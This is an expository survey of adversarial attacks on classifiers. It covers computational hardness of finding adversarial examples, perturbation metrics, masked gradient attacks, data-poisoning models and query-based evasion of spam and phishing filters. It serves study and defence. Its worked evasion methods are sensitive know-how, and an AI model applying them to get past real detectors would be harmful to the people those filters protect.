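# Efficient adversaries and bounded perturbations: what polynomial-time attacks on classifiers can and cannot find

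## Background: the difference between an adversarial example existing and being found

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Research on such alterations goes back at least to 2005 and grew quickly after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a neural network labels differently.

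Theorists make "slightly" exact by fixing a distance measure between inputs and a budget b, the largest distance the attacker may move an input. For strings of bits, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel. Some distances also restrict the attacker to changing only certain coordinates. The ball of radius b around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance b of x, and an adversarial example for x is an input in that ball that the classifier gets wrong.

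A ball can contain an adversarial example that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Cryptography depends on the same kind of gap between what exists and what can be found. An attacker with unlimited time can break any scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key by trying every key, but people use such schemes daily because real attackers don't have that much time. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way.

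The difference matters because adversarial examples are nearly unavoidable for some kinds of input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that, when inputs are drawn uniformly from all n-bit strings, an error rate of 1% is enough to put half of all inputs within about 1.17√n bit changes of a misclassified input. This holds for any classifier and any true labels. For n = 10,000, the distance is 117 bits. More than 10²⁷⁵ strings lie within that distance of any given input, and the theorem provides no method for finding a misclassified one among them. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make the search hard, though, as the simplest classifiers show.

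### An easy case: the linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sign of the total, called the score. In symbols, h(x) = sign(w·x + c), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose the score is positive and the attacker may move every coordinate by up to δ.

Changing coordinate i by an amount e changes the score by wᵢe, whatever happens to the other coordinates, so the attacker can choose each coordinate's change separately. If the score starts out positive, the attacker lowers coordinates with positive weights by δ and raises those with negative weights by δ, which gives x′ = x − δ·sign(w). If the score starts out negative, the attacker uses x′ = x + δ·sign(w) instead. Either way, the score moves towards the boundary by δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and no permitted change moves it further.

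A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 3) and constant c = −1 gives the input x = (1, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.1, so it outputs +1. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most δ = 0.2, the best change is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2). This gives x′ = (0.8, 0.7, 0) and a score of 1.6 − 0.7 + 0 − 1 = −0.1, which flips the output. With δ = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, to 0.5, so the attacker can tell immediately that no permitted change will work.

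The same reasoning applies to binary inputs with a Hamming budget. With the same weights, the input (1, 0, 1) has a score of 4. Flipping the first bit lowers the score by 2, the second by 1, and the third by 3. An attacker with a budget of two bits flips the first and third, which give the largest drops, and reaches (0, 0, 0), with a score of −1. Sorting the drops is quick for any n. An attacker who ignored the weights and tried every binary input would have only 8 to check here, but with 100 bits there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

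The shortcut works because the score is a sum with one separate term for each coordinate. In a network with several layers, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can no longer choose the change to each coordinate separately.

### The attack as a game

Cryptographers define the security of encryption schemes by describing a game and bounding the attacker's chance of winning it. Garg and colleagues carry this over to classifiers. A challenger plays against an adversary:

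1. The challenger draws labelled examples at random from a distribution D and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example from D, an input x with its true label y, and hands it to the adversary.
3. The adversary, who can query h and draw further examples from D, returns an input x′.

The adversary wins if x′ lies within distance b of x and h(x′) ≠ y. It may return x unchanged, which wins whenever h already misclassifies x.

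Garg and colleagues also let the classifier signal that it has detected tampering by outputting a special symbol in place of a label. The adversary loses if the classifier outputs this symbol on an altered input, but outputting it on an unaltered input counts as an ordinary error. Without this second rule, a classifier that often refused to label unaltered inputs could have a lower error rate under attack than with no attack.

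The adversarial risk of h is the highest probability of winning for any adversary with budget b, with no limit on computation. Such an adversary can search the whole ball, so the adversarial risk is the probability that the ball around a random x contains a winning x′. The computational risk is the highest probability of winning among efficient adversaries. Garg and colleagues measure computation by circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates the adversary needs for inputs of length n. A classifier has computational risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), adversaries of size s(n) win with probability at most R(n) plus a negligible amount.

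A probability is negligible if, for every fixed k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. At n = 100, 2⁻ⁿ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and 1/n³ is one in a million. The definition uses this threshold because an adversary can repeat an attack. An attack that works one time in n³ will probably work at least once in a few times n³ tries, which is still a polynomial amount of effort, while a negligible chance of success remains negligible after any polynomial number of tries.

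An adversary who always returns x unchanged wins exactly as often as the classifier errs, so neither risk can be lower than the ordinary error rate. The computational risk can exceed the adversarial risk by at most that negligible allowance. If a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and has an adversarial risk of 90%, its computational risk could be anywhere between the two. The limit on the attacker's time doesn't protect the classifier at all if the computational risk is 90%, and protects it more the closer that risk is to 2%, where efficient attacks add no errors to the ordinary ones.

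### Three ways to count a win

The game above compares h(x′) with the true label of the original input. Other papers use other comparisons, which Diochnos and colleagues sorted into a taxonomy. Write t(x) for the true label of x. Then x′ is a win for the adversary:

- if the label of the original is lost, h(x′) ≠ t(x);
- or if the prediction changes, h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- or if x′ lies in the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the truth, h(x′) ≠ t(x′).

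The choice among the three conditions seldom matters for photographs. If the classifier is right about x and no change within the budget alters the true label, all three hold or fail together. Otherwise they can differ, even when inputs have only two bits. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when the first bit is 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. Its only mistake is on the input (1,0). Suppose also that the adversary can change at most one bit.

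| Adversary's move | h and t before | h and t after | Original label lost | Prediction changes | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) to (1,0) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | win | win | win |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | win | win | no |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | no | no | win |
| (1,0) left alone | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | win | no | win |

Moving (1,1) to (0,1) changes the true label, and the classifier's prediction correctly changes too, yet two of the conditions count this as a successful attack. Moving (0,0) to (1,0) causes the classifier to make a mistake, but the same two conditions don't count it as a successful attack.

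The disagreement can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of this kind, called monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits, and the classifier lists those 4 and 96 others. On a uniformly random input, changing the prediction takes 50 bit flips on average, by their formula. Reaching the error region takes about 2. Once the 4 bits in the true rule are set to 1, the correct output is 1, but the classifier will almost certainly still output 0 because at least one of its other 96 bits is 0. This classifier would therefore seem very robust to anyone who measured only changes of prediction.

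A perfect classifier shows the opposite distortion. If h agrees with t everywhere, the error region is empty and the adversary can never win, but under either of the other conditions it still wins near any point where t changes. Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error region as the default, and they are surely right about what "misclassified" means. But this definition is hard to apply, because checking h(x′) ≠ t(x′) requires the true label of an input that may never have occurred before, whereas y comes with the data. Suggala and colleagues give a stricter definition, which counts a win only if the true label stays the same and the classifier gets x′ wrong.

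### What the attacker can see

An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs to h and read the labels it returns. An adversary with white-box access has the full description of h, such as every weight of a network. Garg and colleagues use black-box access in their basic game and treat white-box access as a stronger attack model, which is possible whenever the description of h has polynomial size.

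For some classifiers, whenever an adversarial example exists, an efficient adversary can find it. One example is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. The adversary starts with the string of all ones, on which the output is 1, and sets each bit to zero in turn, leaving the others at one. The output drops to 0 exactly when the changed bit is on the list. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, the adversary therefore learns the whole rule after n queries, where n is the number of bits, so black-box access is as good as white-box access.

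An adversary who aims for the error region needs to learn the true label t(x′), so it makes sense to let that adversary query t as well. This access can help the adversary a lot, because there may be no efficient program that computes t.

When the training algorithm is efficient and D is easy to sample, the challenger also runs in polynomial time. An attacker can then refute a claim of computational robustness in practice by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than the claim allows.

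### Polynomial time, NP and the level above

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k, where n is the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers have such proofs.

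Attackers usually want the nearest adversarial example. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) explains the standard way to turn this search into yes-or-no questions, which is to add a threshold. The attacker asks whether the prediction changes on any input within distance b, and finds the smallest such distance by repeatedly halving the range of possible values for b. For strings of 10,000 bits, 14 questions are enough.

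If the classifier runs in polynomial time, the question of whether some x′ within a given distance of x is classified differently is in NP. Such an x′ proves that the answer is "yes", and it can be checked by measuring its distance from x and running the classifier on both. The claim that x is safe, meaning that no such x′ exists, is in coNP because a single x′ refutes it. A defender has no equally obvious short proof that x is safe.

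Training a robust classifier adds the question of whether there exists a permitted setting of the weights such that the prediction stays the same for all x′ in the ball. If every setting were permitted, the answer would trivially be yes, since a network with every weight at zero gives every input the same label. Questions of this "exists, for all" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. No one knows how to check a proposed setting of the weights quickly in general, because checking it means answering a coNP question.

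A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for the other classes. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that, for a common kind of neural network, the attack question is NP-complete, the safety question is coNP-complete, and the training question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

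These hardness results rule out efficient algorithms only if P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A proof that some fast attack succeeds does not depend on the answer.

### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If attacking is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer for every combination of classifier, input and budget. A single family of hard networks is enough for this to hold. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their proofs use networks built to compute logical formulas, without considering how likely training is to produce such networks. Lance Fortnow makes the general point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that practical solvers could handle the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP,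 and that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow ever to use.

In the attack game, the challenger trains h on random data and draws x at random. A low computational risk therefore means that efficient adversaries fail on most draws, and a few hard instances aren't enough to establish that. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes on a problem that is hard in the worst case, while on a problem that is hard on average, every efficient algorithm fails on a set of inputs that has noticeable probability under a given distribution.

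An average-case problem therefore includes the distribution of its inputs. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a random one often has an obvious factor. That does not help with the product of two large random primes, and Recht wrote on 30 November 2026 that he still knew of no efficient algorithm for factoring. Average-case theory mostly considers distributions that an efficient procedure can sample. If any distribution were allowed, the distinction between average-case and worst-case difficulty would disappear, because there is an artificial distribution on which any algorithm that does well on average would yield one that does well in the worst case.

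Cryptography needs a particular form of average-case hardness, the one-way function. Such a function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding any input that f maps to the same value. When Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote their survey, nobody had derived the existence of one-way functions from P ≠ NP. They describe results that rule out one natural style of proof, in which the reduction must fix all its queries in advance.

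A proof that P ≠ NP would not, on its own, protect a classifier in the attack game. Garg and colleagues make the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist, and use these functions to build digital signatures, which are short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

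## How allowed changes are measured and confined to chosen coordinates

The attack game needs a rule for how much the attacker may change an input. Researchers have revised this rule several times since 2004, usually because they had moved to a new kind of data. A result proved under one version of the rule can fail under another.

### Costs per feature in spam filtering

Spammers add harmless words to their emails to get past filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this by giving each feature i of an email a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) for changing its value from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. The cost of turning x into x′ is the sum over all features. In one scenario each added word cost the spammer one unit, and in another each added character cost a tenth of a unit. Getting one spam email through was worth 20 units, so the spammer could afford to add 20 words in the first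 scenario or 200 characters in the second. This budget was based on the spammer's finances, not on what a reader would notice. In one test, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 unmodified spam emails, and all 481 once the spammer could add words.

The spammer in these two scenarios never deletes anything, because the message must keep its sales pitch, so a deletion in effect has infinite cost. Dalvi and colleagues use infinite costs explicitly in a simplified model, where turning x into x′ either costs one unit or is impossible. They also assume the triangle inequality, meaning that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through another value. They don't assume symmetry, which suits a setting where words can be added at low cost but not removed.

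A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a simpler cost, the sum of aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ| over all features, where xᵃ is the email the spammer would most like to send, x is the altered email, and each aᵢ is a positive weight. Removing the product's name hurts the sales pitch more than removing most other words, so the name gets a larger weight. If every weight is 1 and each feature records whether a word is present, the cost is the number of words added or removed, which is the Hamming distance.

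Weighted Hamming distance is the sum of the weights αᵢ of the coordinates that change, however far each one moves. With weights (1, 1, 5), changing the first two coordinates gives a distance of 2, and changing only the third gives 5. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) scales the weights so that their squares add up to n, the number of coordinates. No weight can then exceed √n, so changing a coordinate can add a lot to the distance but is never ruled out.

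### Balls around images

Image researchers wanted changes too small to see, so they measured them with distances from geometry. The ℓₚ distance between x and x′ is (|x₁ − x′₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the total absolute change, and for p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, it approaches the largest change to any one coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ distance. By convention, the ℓ₀ distance is the number of changed coordinates, also called the Hamming distance.

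The paper by Szegedy and colleagues that started the wave of work on images used ℓ₂. Attackers soon turned to ℓ∞, under which a single step can move every pixel value by the same amount, as in the attack on a linear classifier. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ₂, 24 for ℓ₁ and 360 for ℓ₀, or 120 whole pixels.

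These budgets allow different changes. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ₂ distance is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ budget, and the ℓ₁ distance is about 96, four times the ℓ₁ budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 uses exactly the ℓ₂ budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. A classifier that resists every change within one budget may therefore be highly vulnerable to changes within another.

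On bit strings, the ℓ₁ distance equals the Hamming distance and the ℓ₂ distance is its square root, so a budget in either one limits how many bits can change. The ℓ∞ distance is useless for this because any two different strings are at distance exactly 1, so a budget below 1 forbids every change and a budget of 1 allows all of them.

### Sparse changes and patches

Sparse attacks use an ℓ₀ budget, which limits how many pixels the attacker can alter but not how much each one changes. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, tests budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels.

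The ℓ₀ count satisfies the axioms of a distance, but it isn't a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. Its ball also isn't convex. With a budget of one coordinate, the attacker may add (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which changes two coordinates. Zhong and colleagues say that attacks need more steps to find strong changes within non-convex sets like this one.

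An ℓ₁ budget gives a convex set and is a common substitute, but it doesn't guarantee sparse changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two attacks with almost the same p and finds that the number of changed coordinates also depends on the optimisation algorithm.

A patch attack is also sparse, but it confines its changes to a single region, as a sticker on a road sign would. *CertMask* (2025) describes the region with a mask r, which is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is x′ = r⊙z + (1 − r)⊙x, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and z is the attacker's chosen content. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) allows one square covering 2.4% of the pixels, at any location and with any content. On a 32 × 32 image this is a 5 × 5 square, which fits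 in 28 × 28 = 784 positions.

### Tables with columns that cannot change

Geometric distances work badly for tabular data, such as the records that banks, hospitals and network monitors classify. A column may hold a date of birth that the attacker cannot alter, or a category for which "slightly more" has no meaning. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on such data. It reports that attacks typically mask the features that must stay fixed, so that only the others can change. In one of its examples, switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, so the distance is small, but the applicant is now a worse risk and a classifier that responds by refusing the loan has made no mistake.

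Programs usually store a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that switching to another category then flips two bits. A Hamming budget of 1 would therefore prevent every category in the table from changing, probably unintentionally.

Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. *TabAttackBench* (2025) measures proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. *CaFA*, an attack system by Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), puts the features on a common scale, then combines the number of changed features with the largest change. Others still use the image rules. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change every feature of a network-traffic record within an ℓ∞ budget, so they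 don't claim that real traffic could produce every altered record.

### The restricted metric

All of these cases with fixed columns or pixels fit one definition. Let S be the set of free coordinates, the ones the attacker may change, and call the rest frozen. Take any distance d on the free coordinates, such as the Hamming distance or an ℓₚ distance with p ≥ 1, and write x_S for the free part of x. The restricted metric is:

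- d_S(x, x′) = d(x_S, x′_S) if x and x′ agree on every frozen coordinate;
- d_S(x, x′) = ∞ otherwise.

d_S is an extended metric, meaning it can take the value ∞ but otherwise satisfies the axioms of a distance. It is never negative. If d_S(x, x′) = 0, then x and x′ agree on the frozen coordinates because the distance is finite, and on the free ones because d is zero, so x = x′. It is symmetric because swapping x and x′ does not change the definition.

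That leaves the triangle inequality, d_S(x, x″) ≤ d_S(x, x′) + d_S(x′, x″). It holds automatically if either term on the right is infinite. If both are finite, x, x′ and x″ all have the same frozen values, so the inequality follows from the triangle inequality for d.

For n bits with k of them free, the metric divides the inputs into 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ groups of 2ᵏ inputs each, and an attacker with a finite budget cannot move from one group to another. A patch attacker has slightly more freedom because it can choose S from a list, which has 784 entries for the 5 × 5 patch.

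### Who enforces the restriction

In practical attacks, the attacker's program confines changes to the chosen coordinates. It multiplies each proposed change by a mask that is 1 for free coordinates and 0 for frozen ones, then adjusts the result to fit the budget.

In the attack game, the challenger can enforce the limits instead. It holds the original x, so it can measure the distance between x′ and x on the free coordinates and reject x′ if that distance exceeds the budget or any frozen coordinate has changed. This check takes polynomial time for all the distances above. It also suits theorems better because it lets the attacker use any method, whereas the failure of a masked gradient attack shows only that this one attack failed. Garg and colleagues mention an attacker who can modify only part of an image as a natural variant of their game.

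A classifier in use has no such referee. A bank that receives a loan application has no honest copy to compare it with, so the choice of S is an assumption about what the attacker controls. Garg and colleagues do not rely on this assumption for one part of their construction, where they use an error-correcting code so that changing what a block of the input encodes would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

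The free coordinates can also be chosen at random. In p-tampering, each coordinate becomes free with probability p, independently of the others. The model comes from research on poisoned training data, where each coordinate is one of m training examples. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) defines the process one coordinate, or block, at a time. The attacker's algorithm generates each free block after seeing the earlier blocks, and every other block is drawn from the honest distribution conditioned on the earlier blocks.

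An attacker is much weaker when S is chosen at random than when the attacker chooses it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares the two cases for training on m examples, where some bad outcome has probability μ without interference. Earlier p-tampering attacks, which can change each example with probability p, raise μ by an amount on the order of μp. An attacker who chooses which examples to change can raise it close to 1 by changing on the order of √m of them. With m = 10,000, μ = 10% and p = 1%, a p-tampering attacker can change about 100 examples, which equals √m, but μp is only 0.1 percentage points.

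According to *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), a p-tampering attacker gains nothing from seeing the original value of a free block, because it can draw a fresh sample and treat that as the original. Seeing the original value does affect what an attacker can do if it chooses which blocks to change, probably because it can leave a block alone when the original value already suits it and save its budget for another.

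### One masked step, worked by hand

Many attacks on neural networks use projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's score f changes with each coordinate, takes a step in the useful direction, and then projects, replacing the result with the nearest point in the allowed set. With a mask m, a step that lowers the score is

x ← Π(x − α · m⊙sign(∇f(x))),

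where α is the step size, ∇f is the gradient and Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each coordinate to within b of its original value and to its legal range. For a budget of k pixels, a version that *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes keeps the k pixels with the largest changes.

A hypothetical phishing detector uses four features between 0 and 1: how new the web address is, the share of links that stay on the page's own site, the share that lead to well-known sites, and whether the page has a contact form (0 or 1). It flags a page when f(x) = 0.8 + x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ − 2x₄ is above zero. The attacker can't make the address older, so the mask is (0, 1, 1, 1). The step size is 0.4 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.3.

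| Stage | New address | Own-site links | Known-site links | Contact form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After the masked step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| After projection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| After rounding and repair | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A valid alternative | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The gradient is (1, −2, −1, −2), so the step raises the three free features by 0.4 each, and projection cuts each increase to 0.3. The detector would accept the resulting feature values, but no real page can have them. The contact-form feature, which must be 0 or 1, is 0.3, and the shares of two non-overlapping kinds of link add up to 140%. Ben-Tov and colleagues illustrate the same faults with a yes-or-no feature set to 0.5, and a page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

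Rounding the contact-form value gives 0, which undoes that change. The nearest link shares that add up to 100% are 0.6 and 0.4, and with those the detector flags the page again. But a valid adversarial example was available, as the last row shows. Own-site links lower the score twice as fast as known-site links, and the two shares must total 100%, so the attacker should have cut known-site links to make room for more own-site links.

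Repairing an input after the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract relations between features from data. Their attack respects each feature's type, and a solver then adjusts the input to satisfy the relations, with heuristics to keep it misclassified. This is much more complex than clipping each coordinate separately. When the relations are arbitrary logical formulas, finding the nearest valid input can be NP-hard.

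Silva and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects network intrusions, using 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical features. HopSkipJumpAttack, which was designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Once they discounted distant and invalid records, the figure fell to 0.12%. When they rounded the numbers and repaired the categories after the attack, it was 42.9%.

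Even 42.9% understates the classifier's weakness, because another attack, A2PM, altered 89.2% of the predictions. They had configured A2PM in advance with the categories and the permitted range of numerical changes. It took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJumpAttack took more than three minutes. Their worst-case robustness score for the classifier was 73 out of 100 under the unrestricted attacks and 13 under the ones that produced valid records.

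### What restriction does to the search

If an attacker can change only k bits of an input, it can try every possibility in at most 2ᵏ queries. For k = 20 this is 1,048,576 queries, which is trivial for a computer. If the input has n bits and k is at most c·log₂n for some constant c, then 2ᵏ is at most nᶜ, which is polynomial in n. For example, an input of 1,024 bits with 20 changeable bits meets this condition with c = 2.

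With logarithmically many free bits, an efficient adversary can search exhaustively and will find a successful attack whenever one exists. It therefore does as well as an unbounded adversary, so the computational risk is no lower than the adversarial risk, and no cryptographic assumption can protect the classifier. But if k can be as large as n, the attack question on the networks Marro and Lombardi studied is NP-hard, because the allowed cases include leaving every coordinate free.

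A Hamming budget instead limits how many bits can be flipped. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 bits. There are 80,007,984 ways to flip exactly three of them, and about 2 × 10²² ways to flip ten. At a million queries a second, trying them all takes 80 seconds for three flips and about 700 million years for ten. For n bits and a fixed budget b, the number of choices is at most about nᵇ, which is polynomial in n, but trying them all soon becomes impractical as b grows. Restricting which bits can change reduces the number further. If only 100 of the 784 bits are free, there are 161,700 ways to flip three.

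These counts assume that each coordinate is a single bit. Etesami and colleagues note that even continuous inputs become discrete when a computer rounds them, but each coordinate can then take many values. With 256 levels per colour value, three free values give about 17 million combinations and ten give about 10²⁴. The 5 × 5 patch has 75 free values, which allow more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible contents, so trying every one is far harder than trying all 784 positions.

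In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) searched only the easy part of the problem, which is where to place a patch. They pasted ready-made patches onto 224 × 224 images, using a grid of 12,544 positions. At a random position, a 50 × 50 patch called "Plate" fooled a standard network on 39% of the images the network otherwise classified correctly. For 84% of images, at least one position worked. They ran about 110 million predictions, enough for roughly 8,800 complete sweeps of the grid. Covering every image, patch and size would have taken 19 billion.

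Freezing coordinates can also make a successful attack impossible, whatever the budget. The earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) gives the input (1, 0, 1) a score of 4. If the third bit is frozen, flipping both of the others lowers the score only to 1, which is still positive, so the label doesn't change.

The same can happen across a whole distribution. Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, and a classifier errs exactly when the first seven bits are all 1, which gives it an error rate of 1/128, or about 0.8%. An attacker who can change any bit can reach the error region from every input by flipping at most seven bits. If those seven bits are frozen, the adversarial risk under the error-region definition stays at 1/128, even though the attacker can change the other 9,993 bits. An attack theorem that allows frozen coordinates therefore needs some assumption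 about where the errors lie. If instead those seven bits are the only free ones, the attacker succeeds on every input and has at most 128 strings to try.

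## 2005 to 2021: attackers limited in how many queries they may make

Trying every permitted change tests only one input per query. An attacker who knows what kind of classifier it faces can succeed with far fewer queries, because it can then learn about many inputs from one answer.

Lowd and Meek formalized this problem in 2005. A spammer starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other email to see whether the filter accepts it. Each possible email has a cost, and the spammer wants the lowest-cost email that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE k-learnable (short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds an accepted input at no more than k times the minimum cost. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the lengths of the descriptions of the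 classifier and the two starting inputs.

The definition limits only the number of queries, so the attacker may compute without limit between them. The attacker also doesn't have to learn the whole classifier. For instance, if the cost function assigns every input the same value, the attacker can send the accepted email it already has and make no queries.

### Recovering a linear classifier from its labels

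The earlier attack on a linear classifier used its weights. Lowd and Meek showed how to recover them from labels alone when each feature can be any real number. Suppose a filter blocks an input when 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > 1, and the attacker knows it blocks (1, 0, 1) and accepts (0, 0, 0).

1. The attacker walks from the blocked input to the accepted one, changing one feature at a time. The filter still blocks (0, 0, 1) but accepts (0, 0, 0), so the third feature matters and has a positive weight. This takes at most one query per feature.
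2. A binary search on the third feature finds the boundary at x₃ = 1/3.
3. The attacker lowers the third feature by one more unit, to (0, 0, −2/3).
4. From there, it changes each of the other features until the filter blocks the input again. This takes an increase of 1.5 in the first feature or a decrease of 3 in the second.

Changing the third feature by 1 would return the point to the boundary, so the first feature's weight is 1/1.5 = 2/3 of the third's, and the second's is −1/3 of the third's. The attacker now has the weights (2/3, −1/3, 1), which are the true ones divided by 3. These are enough to reproduce the classifier, because dividing the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The attacker finds each distance by doubling the change until the label flips and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, so extra digits of precision take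 few queries.

If the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the minimum-cost attack alters only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its cost per unit. With equal costs, the attacker lowers the third feature of (1, 0, 1) by 4/3. If changing that feature costs twice as much per unit as changing the others, lowering the first feature by 2 costs less. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε > 0. The method relies on features having no upper or lower limits. In the equal-cost attack, the third feature ends at −1/3, which would be impossible if it were a word count.

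### When features are only present or absent

When features are binary, line searches don't work and Lowd and Meek's guarantee is weaker. If every change counts equally, their attacker can find an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an accepted email and lists how it differs from the email it wants to send. It then tries undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with one new one, and keeps any step that leaves the email accepted. Each successful step reduces the number of changes by one, and with n features there are at most about n³ steps to try in each round.

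The search can stop before it finds the smallest set of changes that works. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by at least 10, and can choose from three changes that lower it by 4 each and two that lower it by 5 each. If the search starts with the three 4s, undoing one reduces the total to 8, and replacing two of them with one 5 reduces it to 9. Both are below 10, so the search stops at three changes, although the two 5s would have been enough.

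The search can't stop with more than twice the minimum number of changes, though. If the attacker must lower the score by G and the best attack does this with m changes, the strongest of those changes lowers it by at least G/m. If the search has stopped with more than 2m changes, undoing any one of them leaves at least 2m changes that together lower the score by less than G, and the two weakest of these together lower it by less than G/m. Replacing those two with the strongest change from the best attack would have kept the email accepted, so the search would not have stopped. The full proof also deals with changes that the two attacks share.

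Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this search on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to add or disguise, the median attack took about 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took about 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but had to change more words. Over half the attacks came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered, which were 16% of the total for one filter and 28% for the other. A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical, since a spammer who sent 261,000 test emails to one account would probably attract attention.

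### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers whose boundary may curve, as long as either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. One example is a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere and blocks everything outside it. Mapping the boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, so the paper's attacks instead search directly for an accepted input close to the one the attacker wants to send.

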